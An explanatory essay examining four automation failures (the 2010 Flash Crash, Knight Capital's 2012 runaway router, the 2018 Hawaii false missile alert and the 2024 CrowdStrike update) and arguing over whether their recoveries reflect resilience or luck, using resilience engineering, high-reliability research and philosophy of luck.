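# Do recovered automation failures show resilience or luck?

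## Four automation failures and how each one ended

An automation failure is a breakdown in which a computer system carries out a mistake faster, or in more places at once, than people can follow. Stock exchanges, emergency alert networks and company computers pass wrong instructions from machine to machine as fast as right ones. Four of the best-known failures are the Flash Crash on US financial markets in May 2010, the runaway trading software that nearly bankrupted the broker Knight Capital in August 2012, the false warning of a missile attack on Hawaii in January 2018, and the CrowdStrike security update that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. All four spread within seconds or minutes and then stopped, and the systems involved were mostly working again within hours or days.

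A *cascade* is a failure in which one error sets off further failures in connected systems. The *initiating error* is the single wrong action or faulty component that starts it. A *barrier* is anything that stops or shrinks a cascade, whether someone built it beforehand or improvised it during the failure. A system has achieved *recovery* when it works normally again. A market can recover in this sense while people who traded at the wrong moment stay poorer, so it helps to track losses separately.

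The four endings may show resilience, a dependable ability to contain errors and recover from them in varied circumstances. They may instead show luck, if slightly different circumstances outside anyone's control would have turned the same errors into disasters.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. By 2:00 pm Eastern time the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, was down about 1.5%. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The company owned shares and sold the futures to protect itself against a further fall, as large investors routinely do.

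The trouble was how the company sold them. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the account published that September by the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to that account, the company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". A program with that setting sells faster when the market gets busier, and it does not stop at any price. This is the nearest thing to an initiating error in the Flash Crash, though the term fits less well here than in the three later cases, because the order was deliberate and the program worked as its users had set it.

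For the first few minutes, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between linked markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market. High-frequency firms do not hold large positions for long, so they soon began to sell too. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which sped up the selling program, but it brought in no one who wanted to keep the contracts. Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, investors with a longer-term reason to sell sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those with a longer-term reason to buy bought about 50,000. At 2:45:28 pm, buy orders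 remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day.

How much blame the one large order deserves is debatable. Kirilenko and colleagues, using records that identified the account behind every trade, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price ahead of slower traders. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) notes that the same seller, and others, had carried out hedges of similar size before. The order probably did so much damage because it came when traders were nervous and demand was thinning.

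A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-Mini trades, stopped the fall. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a set level, and in a fast fall one such order can trigger the next. If the waiting stop orders would move the E-Mini's price more than six index points in either direction, the exchange's software pauses trading for a few seconds. It had done so several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008. On 6 May the pause began at 2:45:28 pm and lasted five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 pm the E-Mini was almost back where it had started. It had lost 5.1% in about thirteen minutes and gained 6.4% in the next twenty-three. The pause ended the fall in futures even though the selling program that had started it kept selling until about 2:51 pm, during the recovery.

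The pause covered only the E-Mini, and shares kept falling for a little longer. *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, which SEC chairman Schapiro (2010) gave to Congress five days later, reports that the Dow reached its low at 2:47 pm, 9.16% below the previous day's close, and then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. The drop was not enough to trigger the market-wide trading halt.

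Some individual securities fell much further. Firms that normally stood ready to buy had pulled out, and ordinary investors' stop orders turned into orders to sell at any available price. Where no serious bids remained, those orders could only be matched with "stub quotes", placeholder bids of as little as a cent that nobody expected to have to honour. One share opened above $40, sold for a penny and then closed above $40 again. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share, fared worst, with more than a quarter of them briefly losing over half their price. But by the CFTC and SEC staff's count, about 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 pm price.

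After the close, the exchanges jointly cancelled every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at a price 60% or more away from the last price at 2:40. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities met that test (Schapiro's early count was 286 securities). Industry rules suggested a 10% threshold for events affecting five or more securities but let officials choose a higher one, as they did on 6 May. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) described the process as unclear to traders and a source of further confusion.

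Anyone who had sold at half the normal price therefore kept the loss. Schapiro appears to have estimated such losses in remarks described in notes published by Themis Trading, a brokerage. The crash triggered about $2 billion of small investors' stop orders in half an hour, and if those orders went through at prices 10% too low, the investors lost $200 million. The 10% is an assumption, so the total is only a rough estimate. The Dow finished the day down 3.2%, a large fall but not a historic one.

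### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its failure came from software it had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's order router split each customer's order, which the firm called a parent order, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares as they traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to another part of the software. They did not retest Power Peg, which without the count would keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

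In the summer of 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, because nobody reviewed the work and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. The SEC, whose *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) is the source for this account, concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the event.

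From about 8:01 am on the morning of the failure, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that referred to the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alarms, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. The fault was still in place when the market opened at 9:30 am.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously, however many shares had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

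Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. The account it was in held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The main monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

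So the technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still had the old code, so further orders set off Power Peg there too. Knight told its clients to send their orders elsewhere and stopped the flow some 45 minutes after the open. It lost an average of more than $10 million a minute while the router ran.

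Knight had already had a smaller, related accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

The disruption to the rest of the market was sharp but short. Knight's orders helped to move the price of 75 stocks by more than 5%, and 37 of those moved by more than 10%. Shares in Wizzard Software rose from $3.50 at the previous night's close to above $14. Volatility triggered trading pauses in five stocks. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that the S&P 500 still ended the day only 0.3% down.

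The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six. In those six, it cancelled only trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 am at prices at least 30% away from the day's opening price, according to the notice reproduced in KCUR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012). Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported that the trades in every other stock stood. At least 31 of the 37 stocks that had moved by more than 10% therefore had no cancellations.

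The 30% threshold matched the rule that the SEC had approved after the Flash Crash for events involving twenty or more securities. That rule was meant to remove the discretion officials had used in 2010. Knight had written to the SEC during the consultation to argue for broad principles instead of fixed numbers. Over the weekend after its accident, Knight asked the SEC for an exemption so that it would not have to buy back so many of the mistaken trades. Lincoln Daily News reported that the request failed.

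Knight had to get rid of the shares at its own expense. Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that by 2 August it had traded out of the entire position at a loss of about $440 million. The final loss was $461.1 million, according to Wagner (2012) in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, and Knight took a further charge of $143 million for the damage to its brand and competitive position. A group of investors kept the firm alive with $400 million, arranged in haste. Customers were slower to return. Gandel (2012), in *Trading plummets at Knight Capital*, reported that trading on Knight Match, a Knight system popular with high-frequency firms, was 44% lower in August than in July. On 1 July 2013, eleven months after the accident, Knight merged with a rival, GETCO. That October it agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

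### The Hawaii missile alert, 13 January 2018

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency can send a warning to mobile phones, radio and television across the state. On the morning of 13 January 2018, its night-shift supervisor decided to run a missile drill during the change of shift. The day supervisor heard about it only minutes beforehand, assumed the night shift would take part, and was not in the room when it began. McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee what followed in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*. She was a senior official at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks.

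The drill opened with a recorded message that repeated the word "exercise" but also included the script of a real alert, with the sentence "This is not a drill." Only one employee there took it for a real attack, and his job was to send the alert. The agency did not require a second person to approve the alert. At 8:07 am, phones across Hawaii showed a warning of an inbound ballistic missile and an instruction to take shelter immediately.

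The alert spread as the alerting system's designers had intended. The four national mobile carriers and most broadcasters received it within seconds and relayed it. Neither the mobile network nor the broadcast network gives its participants discretion to question an alert. Some stations did not relay the message, because they had not set their equipment to forward alerts automatically. McGinnis treated that as a defect and told the committee that such messages would go out automatically in future.

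Fowlkes (2018), who headed the FCC's public safety bureau, told a House committee in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that the Hawaii agency realised its mistake very quickly. It cancelled the alert within a few minutes, but a cancellation only stops further transmission, so people who had already read the warning saw nothing new. To tell them it was false, the agency had to send a second message over the same channels, which it had never prepared to do. The drill checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert or giving an all-clear, so staff had to work out what to say and how to send it while the public was taking shelter. According to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, Hawaii's own investigators attributed both the alert and the delay in correcting it to weak management controls, poor software design and human factors.

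The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20 am, the first authoritative word that there was no missile. It reached only people who were on social media or heard from someone who was. The correction to phones and broadcasts went out at 8:45 am, 38 minutes after the alert, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

The correction fully cleared up the false belief, but only after 38 minutes that FCC officials described as a time of widespread panic. Fowlkes was more concerned about a loss that is hard to measure: people who remember a false alarm may not act in the next real emergency.

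### The CrowdStrike update, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software to companies and public bodies. Its main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious fault brings down the whole machine. CrowdStrike updates the sensor through slow, heavily tested releases. Much more often, it sends out small data files that describe the latest methods of attack.

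In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor whose code supplied only 20 values for a type of data file defined as having 21 input fields. For months this did no harm, because every file of that type had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The company's tests used wildcards there too. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out the first file that required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checks such files before release passed it, because that program was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' computers the sensor tried to read a 21st value, reached past the end of the list into other memory, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces these steps and lists the lack of a staged rollout among its findings. If the file had gone to a small group of machines first,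 the company could have seen them crash and held back the rest.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of those in use. Each machine failed separately because of the same file, and the crash did not spread between computers. The failures then cascaded to the airlines, hospitals and other organisations that depended on those machines.

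Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for those that had. The sensor starts early in the boot process, so an affected machine would often crash again before it could download the corrected file. Technicians had to start such machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, often one computer at a time. By 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update, which is within the normal weekly variation of about 1%. That number includes all Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software, many of which never crashed, so 99% is not the share of crashed machines that technicians had repaired.

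The best measurements of the harm come from hospitals. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found that digital services were interrupted at at least 759 US hospitals during the outage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. Of 1,098 disrupted services, the researchers classed 239, or 22%, as patient-facing, 169 as relevant to running the hospital and 58 as relevant to research. These counts don't show how many patients were harmed, if any.

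Delta took the longest of any airline to recover. It told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and lost about $500 million, though CrowdStrike disputed how much of that loss it was responsible for. Estimates for the whole economy are rough. DHInsights, a health technology publication, estimated losses of $5 billion to $10 billion for Fortune 500 companies and close to $2 billion for health care.

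### Timings and lasting losses

Times in the table are measured from the start of each cascade, when the first futures sale took place, the market opened, the alert was sent or the file was released.

| Case | Time to stop the source | Time to recover | Never recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | About 19 minutes for the selling program; the pause had halted the fall in futures after 13 | About 36 minutes | Losses on trades less than 60% away from the 2:40 pm price |
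| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 45 minutes | The market, the same day; Knight needed a rescue within days | Over $460 million, and Knight's independence |
| Hawaii alert, 2018 | A few minutes to cancel, but the alert had reached the public within seconds | 13 minutes on social media, 38 by official alert | 38 minutes of fear, and some trust in later warnings |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | About ten days for 99% of sensors | Cancelled flights, interrupted hospital services and billions of dollars |

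## The case for resilience

Nobody has built a large automated system that never goes wrong, so one failure is weak evidence against the system it happened in. People who read the four endings as resilience put the weight on what happened after the error. At its strongest, their argument runs as follows:

1. Some errors will get past any precautions that people take.
2. The fair test of a system is therefore how well it contains an error and how soon it works normally again.
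3. In all four cases the source of the trouble had stopped within 80 minutes, and normal working returned within minutes, hours or days.
4. The four failures had different causes and struck different kinds of system, so one fortunate circumstance is unlikely to explain all four endings.

Conclusion: connected systems of this kind have a dependable capacity to absorb single errors.

The claim that errors are inevitable has wide support. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, studies how people keep complex systems running. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) uses the American soldiers' acronym SNAFU ("situation normal, all fouled up") to describe the ordinary state of such systems. Designers have limited resources and the world changes after they finish, so no plan or program covers everything. Woods thinks that failures would be more common if people did not notice trouble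 and adapt, and that most of this work goes unseen.

It is harder to defend the claim that four contained errors show a dependable capacity to contain errors. Whether they do depends on what resilience means and on what stopped each cascade.

### Four meanings of resilience

Woods (2015) found that engineers and researchers were using the word for four different things: rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability.

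All four cases show rebound, which is a return to normal after a shock. Rebound does not explain why a system recovered, because a lucky escape would also end in a return to normal.

Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances that designers have foreseen. Woods limits the term to "well-modeled disruptions" in slides on the website of the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022). The Flash Crash is the best example, because engineers at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had foreseen that stop orders could set one another off and had built a pause for that situation. The futures market also absorbed the fund's remaining sales well. FOW reported that the fund had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time of the pause, so buyers took the other 40,000 or so in about six minutes while prices were rising. In Hawaii, by contrast, nobody had prepared a way to correct a false alert.

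Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines graceful extensibility as a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt "when surprise events challenge its boundaries". A hospital emergency department does this when its staff change priorities and find extra resources after a mass-casualty accident. The opposite is brittleness, a rapid collapse in performance once events push a system past what it can handle. The repair of computers by hand after the CrowdStrike update and Hawaii's hastily written correction may both count as graceful extensibility.

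Knight Capital itself was brittle. Woods calls a breakdown "decompensation" when people respond too slowly to keep up with growing trouble. Knight's technicians never caught up with the faulty router, and one attempted repair made things worse. The market in individual shares was also brittle on 6 May 2010, when some prices fell to a cent after the usual buyers withdrew.

Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting through repeated cycles of change. A single recovery cannot show it, but US share trading recovered more than once. The fixed rule for cancelling trades, introduced after the Flash Crash, was already in force when Knight's accident happened.

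Within weeks, CrowdStrike also added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list, began releasing files in stages, and gave customers more control over when they receive them. The company wrote that this particular failure could no longer recur. These changes protect against a known error, but they are only weak evidence of how the company would handle an unfamiliar one.

### What high-reliability researchers observed

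In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study why some organisations do dangerous work with so few accidents. They were soon joined by Karl Weick, and the group looked at US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. It describes how people can make containment dependable, which four outcomes alone cannot show.

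Aircraft carriers were the most extreme case. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a young and largely inexperienced crew that turns over almost completely about every forty months. It credits the ships' safety partly to constant practice. At any moment, nearly everyone aboard is learning one job and teaching another. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck who sees a serious danger must halt flights without asking a superior, and is not punished for being wrong.

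The researchers also credit redundancy, in which a second person or machine can catch an error or take over a task. A landing aircraft hooks a cable, and the crew must set each of the ship's four arresting engines for the aircraft's weight and speed. Separate teams set the engines by hand in separate compartments, while as many as a dozen people listen for mistakes. By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had made 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced crew estimated that the whole fleet had seen six or seven serious errors in twenty years. Rochlin and his colleagues put the rate at about one in a million.

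Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake, and low staff turnover means they build up long experience. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, adds that in emergencies decisions pass to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. Such organisations cannot rely on trial and error, because the first error might leave no chance to try again.

*High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between the theory and what happens in air traffic control, so practice may fall short of this picture. Roberts also concedes that most of this research starts by picking organisations already thought to be reliable.

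The organisations where the four errors began had few of these habits. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, one employee could send an alert to all of Hawaii, and CrowdStrike released its file without a staged rollout. High-reliability theory therefore supports the resilience reading only indirectly. It shows that people can build dependable ways to contain errors, but much of the containment in these cases came from outside the organisation that made the error, from an exchange, investors or customers' own technicians.

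A trading firm can adopt the same habits. In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) studied Tyler Capital, a London firm that had adopted them more fully than others they visited. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both transatlantic cables that carried the firm's monitoring data, although the operator had laid them well apart. The trading system, in the exchange's data centre near Chicago, kept running normally. Staff followed a prepared procedure, decided that their slower backup monitoring was not good enough, and switched the system off.

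It took them almost 30 minutes, which would have cost about $300 million at Knight's rate of loss. Min and Borch think most firms would react faster if the trading itself had failed, but they conclude that reliable trading at machine speed probably needs automatic safeguards in addition to well-trained people.

### Which barriers held

The table sorts the main barriers in the four cases by whether anyone had designed them beforehand.

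| Case | Designed, and worked at least partly | Designed, but did not help | Improvised | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Five-second futures pause | New York Stock Exchange trading halts; market-wide halt, which the fall did not trigger | Threshold for cancelling trades | Price limit in the selling program |
| Knight Capital | Trading pauses in five stocks; cancellation rule; Knight's capital | $2 million account limit | Sending clients elsewhere; $400 million rescue | Review of the installation; working alarms; procedure for disconnecting |
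| Hawaii alert | Cancellation, which stopped further transmission | Confirmation prompt in the alert software | Correction on social media; second official alert | Second person's approval; prepared correction |
| CrowdStrike | Withdrawal of the file | Release tests; stress test; file checker | Repair by hand | Staged rollout; remote repair of crashed machines |

The futures pause is the clearest designed barrier, since it acted without anyone having to make a decision.

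Knight's capital was a more general buffer. Nobody had set it aside for runaway software, but it absorbed a loss that might otherwise have reached the firms Knight traded with. It was barely enough, since Knight needed new money within days. It also did not protect every other trader. The SEC, quoted by Min and Borch, noted that some got worse prices because of Knight's orders and some got better ones.

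CrowdStrike had only a partial barrier, because it could withdraw the file but could not reliably repair the crashed machines remotely. Hawaii's cancellation had a similar limit, since it did nothing for people who had already read the warning.

Some stations had not set their equipment to relay the Hawaii alert. This limited the alert but does not fit the table. Nobody intended it as protection against a false alarm, and it would have done harm in a real attack, so it is better evidence of luck than of resilience.

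This sorting weakens the premise that all four errors were contained, but the premise still holds. The Flash Crash is the only case in which a designed barrier clearly reversed the cascade. In the other three, people had to work out what to do while the harm continued.

### Has the risk in markets fallen?

Kumiega, Sterijevski and Van Vliet (2016), in *Beyond the Flash Crash*, make the boldest case that good engineering explains the markets' recoveries. They argue that, from an engineering point of view, the risk of extreme events caused by market design "has never been lower".

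The main example Kumiega and colleagues give is a failure at the New York Stock Exchange on 8 July 2015. The exchange was down for three and a half hours, but traders sent their orders to other exchanges and the market carried on with few problems. Many high-frequency firms have computers at several exchanges. Kumiega and colleagues point out that regulators may see this as predatory, while an engineer would see spare routes for orders.

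Nasdaq's "self-help" declarations, which allow traders to route orders around a malfunctioning exchange, fell sharply between 2010 and 2014, and some months had none. Trading remained active over the period, so a lack of activity does not explain the fall.

Their third piece of evidence is a rough calculation. They assumed that five large exchanges each handle 300 million messages a day, or about 378 billion a year in total. (The paper prints 3.8 trillion, but its result fits the smaller number.) They counted 31 possible mishaps worldwide in the year to 31 July 2012 and assumed 10,000 bad messages in each. The result is about 0.8 bad messages per million, well below the Six Sigma quality standard of 3.4 per million.

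That year ended the day before Knight's accident. If each of the router's more than 4 million trades counts as one bad message, the accident alone adds more than 10 per million to a year's rate, three times the Six Sigma limit. A single large event can therefore change the result greatly, and large events are the ones that matter for resilience.

The evidence on exchange outages is stronger, but it concerns a different kind of failure. Kumiega and colleagues distinguish the breakdown of a component, such as an exchange, from programs that run out of control or all react in the same way. Knight's accident was a runaway program, and the Flash Crash involved many programs reacting together. Fewer exchange outages would not prevent either kind of failure. In October 2014, while Nasdaq's declarations were falling, the price of US government bonds shot up for six minutes and fell back over the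 next six for no apparent reason, as Min and Borch recount.

Woods objects to this kind of reassurance in general. He lists "a record of improvement" among the reasons organisations give for neglecting their ability to handle surprises. As systems become larger and more efficient, he argues, their average performance improves, but a growing share of their failures are large collapses. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, he called reliability "a record from the past", which is a guide to the future only if conditions stay the same.

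Kumiega and colleagues accept part of this. They describe their data as limited and warn that components which are safe on their own can interact badly, and that even high-quality systems can fail catastrophically. They propose scoring each possible mishap from 1 to 4 for likelihood, severity and difficulty of control, then multiplying the scores. On that measure, better control can make a market safer even if errors are just as common, which is the same idea as judging a system by containment. They establish that by 2015 US share trading had become robust to the loss of one exchange, which is a narrower claim than their headline.

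### When several barriers fail before one holds

Critics can point out that several safeguards failed in these cases before anything worked. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange's trading halts did not calm the market, and its public price data ran late, by more than 20 seconds on average for several stocks. Trading firms' programs found that this data disagreed with faster feeds and stopped trading as a precaution. These pauses protected each firm but together removed buyers from a falling market. The CFTC and SEC staff thought the pauses did not play a dominant role, while later researchers whom Min and Borch cite consider the data problem critical.

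Defenders reply that systems have layered defences because any single layer can fail. If three independent barriers each miss one error in ten, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. A system is therefore working as planned when two barriers fail and the third holds. In the Flash Crash, a further barrier, the market-wide halt, was still available if share prices had fallen further.

The arithmetic works only if the barriers fail independently. Navy crews try to ensure this by putting a separate team at each landing engine. Only a mistake by the control tower can then make all four settings wrong together, and the tower has its own cross-checks. CrowdStrike had several tests, but the stress test and the release tests all used a wildcard in the 21st field, so none of them could reveal the missing value. More tests of the same kind would not have helped much.

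The futures pause was more independent because it responded to waiting stop orders in the futures market and did not need the delayed share prices from New York. The reply is therefore strong for the Flash Crash, but weak for CrowdStrike and weaker still for Hawaii. Hawaii's alert software required confirmation, but the prompt went to the same employee who had mistaken the drill for an attack, and the FCC found that he clicked "yes".

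### Whether improvised recovery is dependable

Much of the recovery in the four cases was improvised, and improvisation can be a dependable skill. NASA's space shuttle controllers trained for faults while expecting the next one to match nothing they had practised. Woods's test is whether the capacity to adapt existed before the surprise, which means people must already have the skills, spare time and authority to act.

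The CrowdStrike repairs pass this test fairly well. Many organisations already employed technicians who could start a computer in recovery mode and delete a file, and they could do the same after another faulty update. However, the number of technicians limited how many computers could be repaired at once. Repairing machines one at a time quickly leads to what Woods calls "saturation", the point at which current demands use up all the capacity to respond. Delta's slow recovery suggests that some organisations had much less spare capacity than others, although the update may not have hit every airline equally hard.

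Hawaii's correction is weaker evidence of resilience, because the agency had prepared neither the wording nor a procedure for issuing one. Knight's rescue looks most like a one-off. Investors stepped in because they judged the firm worth saving, and the next firm in trouble cannot count on investors deciding the same.

An improvised response becomes more dependable when people turn it into a prepared one, as regulators did with the rules for cancelling trades. Otherwise it depends on skills and slack that organisations can easily lose. Skilled improvisation looks effortless from a distance, so managers may unknowingly cut the resources behind it. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one aircraft carrier's preparation for deployment. Rochlin and colleagues, who followed the ship, reported that the crew still completed a difficult exercise, but with visibly higher risks to people and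 equipment.

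## The case for luck

The people who stopped these cascades needed time, help and working equipment, and how much they had of each depended partly on the hour and the day. Those who attribute the recoveries to luck think the circumstances were unusually favourable and that the same errors could have done far more harm at another time. Because this is easy to assert after any narrow escape, luck needs to be defined in a way that allows evidence to count against the claim.

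### What makes an outcome lucky

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard defends the modal account of luck. Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-luck epistemology and pragmatic encroachment*, calls an event lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in close possible worlds where the initial conditions are relevantly similar. A possible world is a way that everything might have gone. In a passage that *Three conceptions of risk* quotes, Pritchard measures a world's closeness by how much would have to change to get there. A lottery win is lucky because the ticket would have lost if a few balls had fallen differently. This morning's sunrise was not lucky, because no small change would have prevented it.

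Luck in this sense comes in degrees. A person is luckier when a sniper's bullet misses them by inches than when it misses by a few feet, and if the bullet passes far enough away, their survival is not due to luck.

On this account, a recovery shows resilience rather than luck if the system would have recovered at nearly any hour and in nearly any conditions in which the error might have occurred.

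People can therefore test the claim that "it was luck". They have to say which circumstances they are holding fixed and which one they are changing, estimate how easily that one could have been different, and work out what would have followed. Sometimes they can try out the alternative. In January 2009 a pilot landed a passenger jet on the Hudson River after geese disabled its engines, and investigators later used flight simulators to test whether it could have reached an airport. *Reimagining history* (Lloyd's of London, 2017) reports that all four attempts to reach the nearest runway succeeded when the pilot turned almost at once, but an attempt with a 35-second delay ended in a crash.

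The definition leaves two things unsettled that matter for the four cases. The first is how many of the close alternatives must go badly. According to Carter and Peterson's *The Modal Account of Luck Revisited*, the standard wording requires the event not to occur in "a wide class" of them. Some philosophers have set the threshold at half. *On luck and modality* gives Russian roulette as a counterexample, because a player has a five in six chance of surviving and is still lucky to survive. So a recovery can be lucky even if it was likely.

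The same paper shows that an outcome can be only a small change away and still be unlikely. A losing lottery ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently, yet nobody thinks every loser has had terrible luck. Likewise, the fact that a small change would have led to disaster does not show that disaster was likely.

It is also unsettled which circumstances to hold fixed. The recovery from the Flash Crash may have been very lucky if the time of day can vary, but not lucky if it is fixed. *On luck and modality* argues that facts about possible worlds cannot settle this choice. For accidents, a workable rule is to vary only what the cause of the error did not determine. Under this rule, the timing was not a matter of luck if the cause also determined when the error occurred.

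### The Flash Crash at another hour

The best-known argument from timing comes from *The Global Financial Markets*, a review for the British government by Dave Cliff, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, and Linda Northrop of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They concluded that on 6 May 2010 the world's financial system "dodged a bullet".

They argue that the crash could have happened at any time that day, because neither the official report nor a more detailed analysis by the data firm Nanex treated the time of day as a cause. If prices had plunged just before the New York market closed at 4:00 pm, trading in shares would have stopped near the bottom, before the rebound could begin. New York would have ended the day with its biggest fall ever and no public explanation, while investors were already afraid that Greece would default on its debts.

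Tokyo would have opened next. Cliff and Northrop think traders there would have had "only one rational reaction: sell". European exchanges would then have opened on 7 May to news of record falls in New York and heavy losses in Tokyo, and their own prices would have plunged. Those falls would have further weakened confidence in Greece and the euro. As far as Cliff and Northrop could tell, only "lucky timing" prevented this.

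They do not estimate how likely that timing was, but a rough estimate is possible. The New York market is open for 390 minutes a day, and the fall and recovery in E-Mini futures took about 36. If the crash was equally likely to begin at any minute, there was about a 9% chance that it would still have been in progress at the close. The chance that the market would have closed during the few minutes when share prices were lowest was closer to 1%. These numbers are crude because demand had been thinning all day, which made a late crash more likely than an early one.

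Several things might also have stopped the fall from spreading after the close. E-Mini futures trade almost around the clock, so they could have rebounded that evening, and Tokyo does not open until about four hours after New York closes. The closing fall would have been a record in points, but at roughly 9% it would have been less than half the 22.6% fall of 19 October 1987. But regulators took nearly five months to publish a full explanation, so traders in Tokyo would have had to guess whether the fall was a malfunction or the start of a new financial crisis. A bad day in Tokyo and Europe seems likely, though a collapse that "dwarfed" every earlier crash, which Cliff and Northrop consider plausible, is much less certain.

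In *Stopping Stammering*, a speech to a commodities conference in London, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2011) said that an earlier crash, in the American morning while European markets were open, "could have instigated a global economic event". Arbitrageurs might have spread the selling to Europe as they spread it from Chicago to New York. Because the crash came in mid-afternoon, he said, it was mostly limited to US markets. Cliff and Northrop quote this speech and reply that a crash a couple of hours later than the real one was a much bigger worry.

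The disagreement comes from different ideas of how a crash spreads. Chilton thinks it spreads through live trading, which is most dangerous when many markets are open together. Cliff and Northrop think it spreads through bad news, which is most dangerous when one market has closed and can no longer correct its prices.

Both channels are real. Cliff and Northrop report that the turmoil of 6 May spread to currency markets, where some exchange rates swung wildly. But if the crash had come in the morning, European traders would have seen American prices rebound within the hour, and Chilton does not explain why European prices would not have rebounded too. His alternative could more easily have happened than the other, since London and New York trade at the same time for about two hours, nearly a third of the American trading day, but it would probably also have done less harm.

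So three well-informed people imagined changing the timing of the same crash, in opposite directions, and found a possible catastrophe both times. None of them had a model that could show which was worse. This kind of reasoning is useful for finding dangers but much less useful for ranking them. Cliff and Northrop recognise this problem and call for national simulations of financial markets, like those used in weather forecasting, to estimate the probabilities of different outcomes. If they and Chilton are both right, the crash happened to fall between two dangerous periods, which would make its timing luckier than either side claims.

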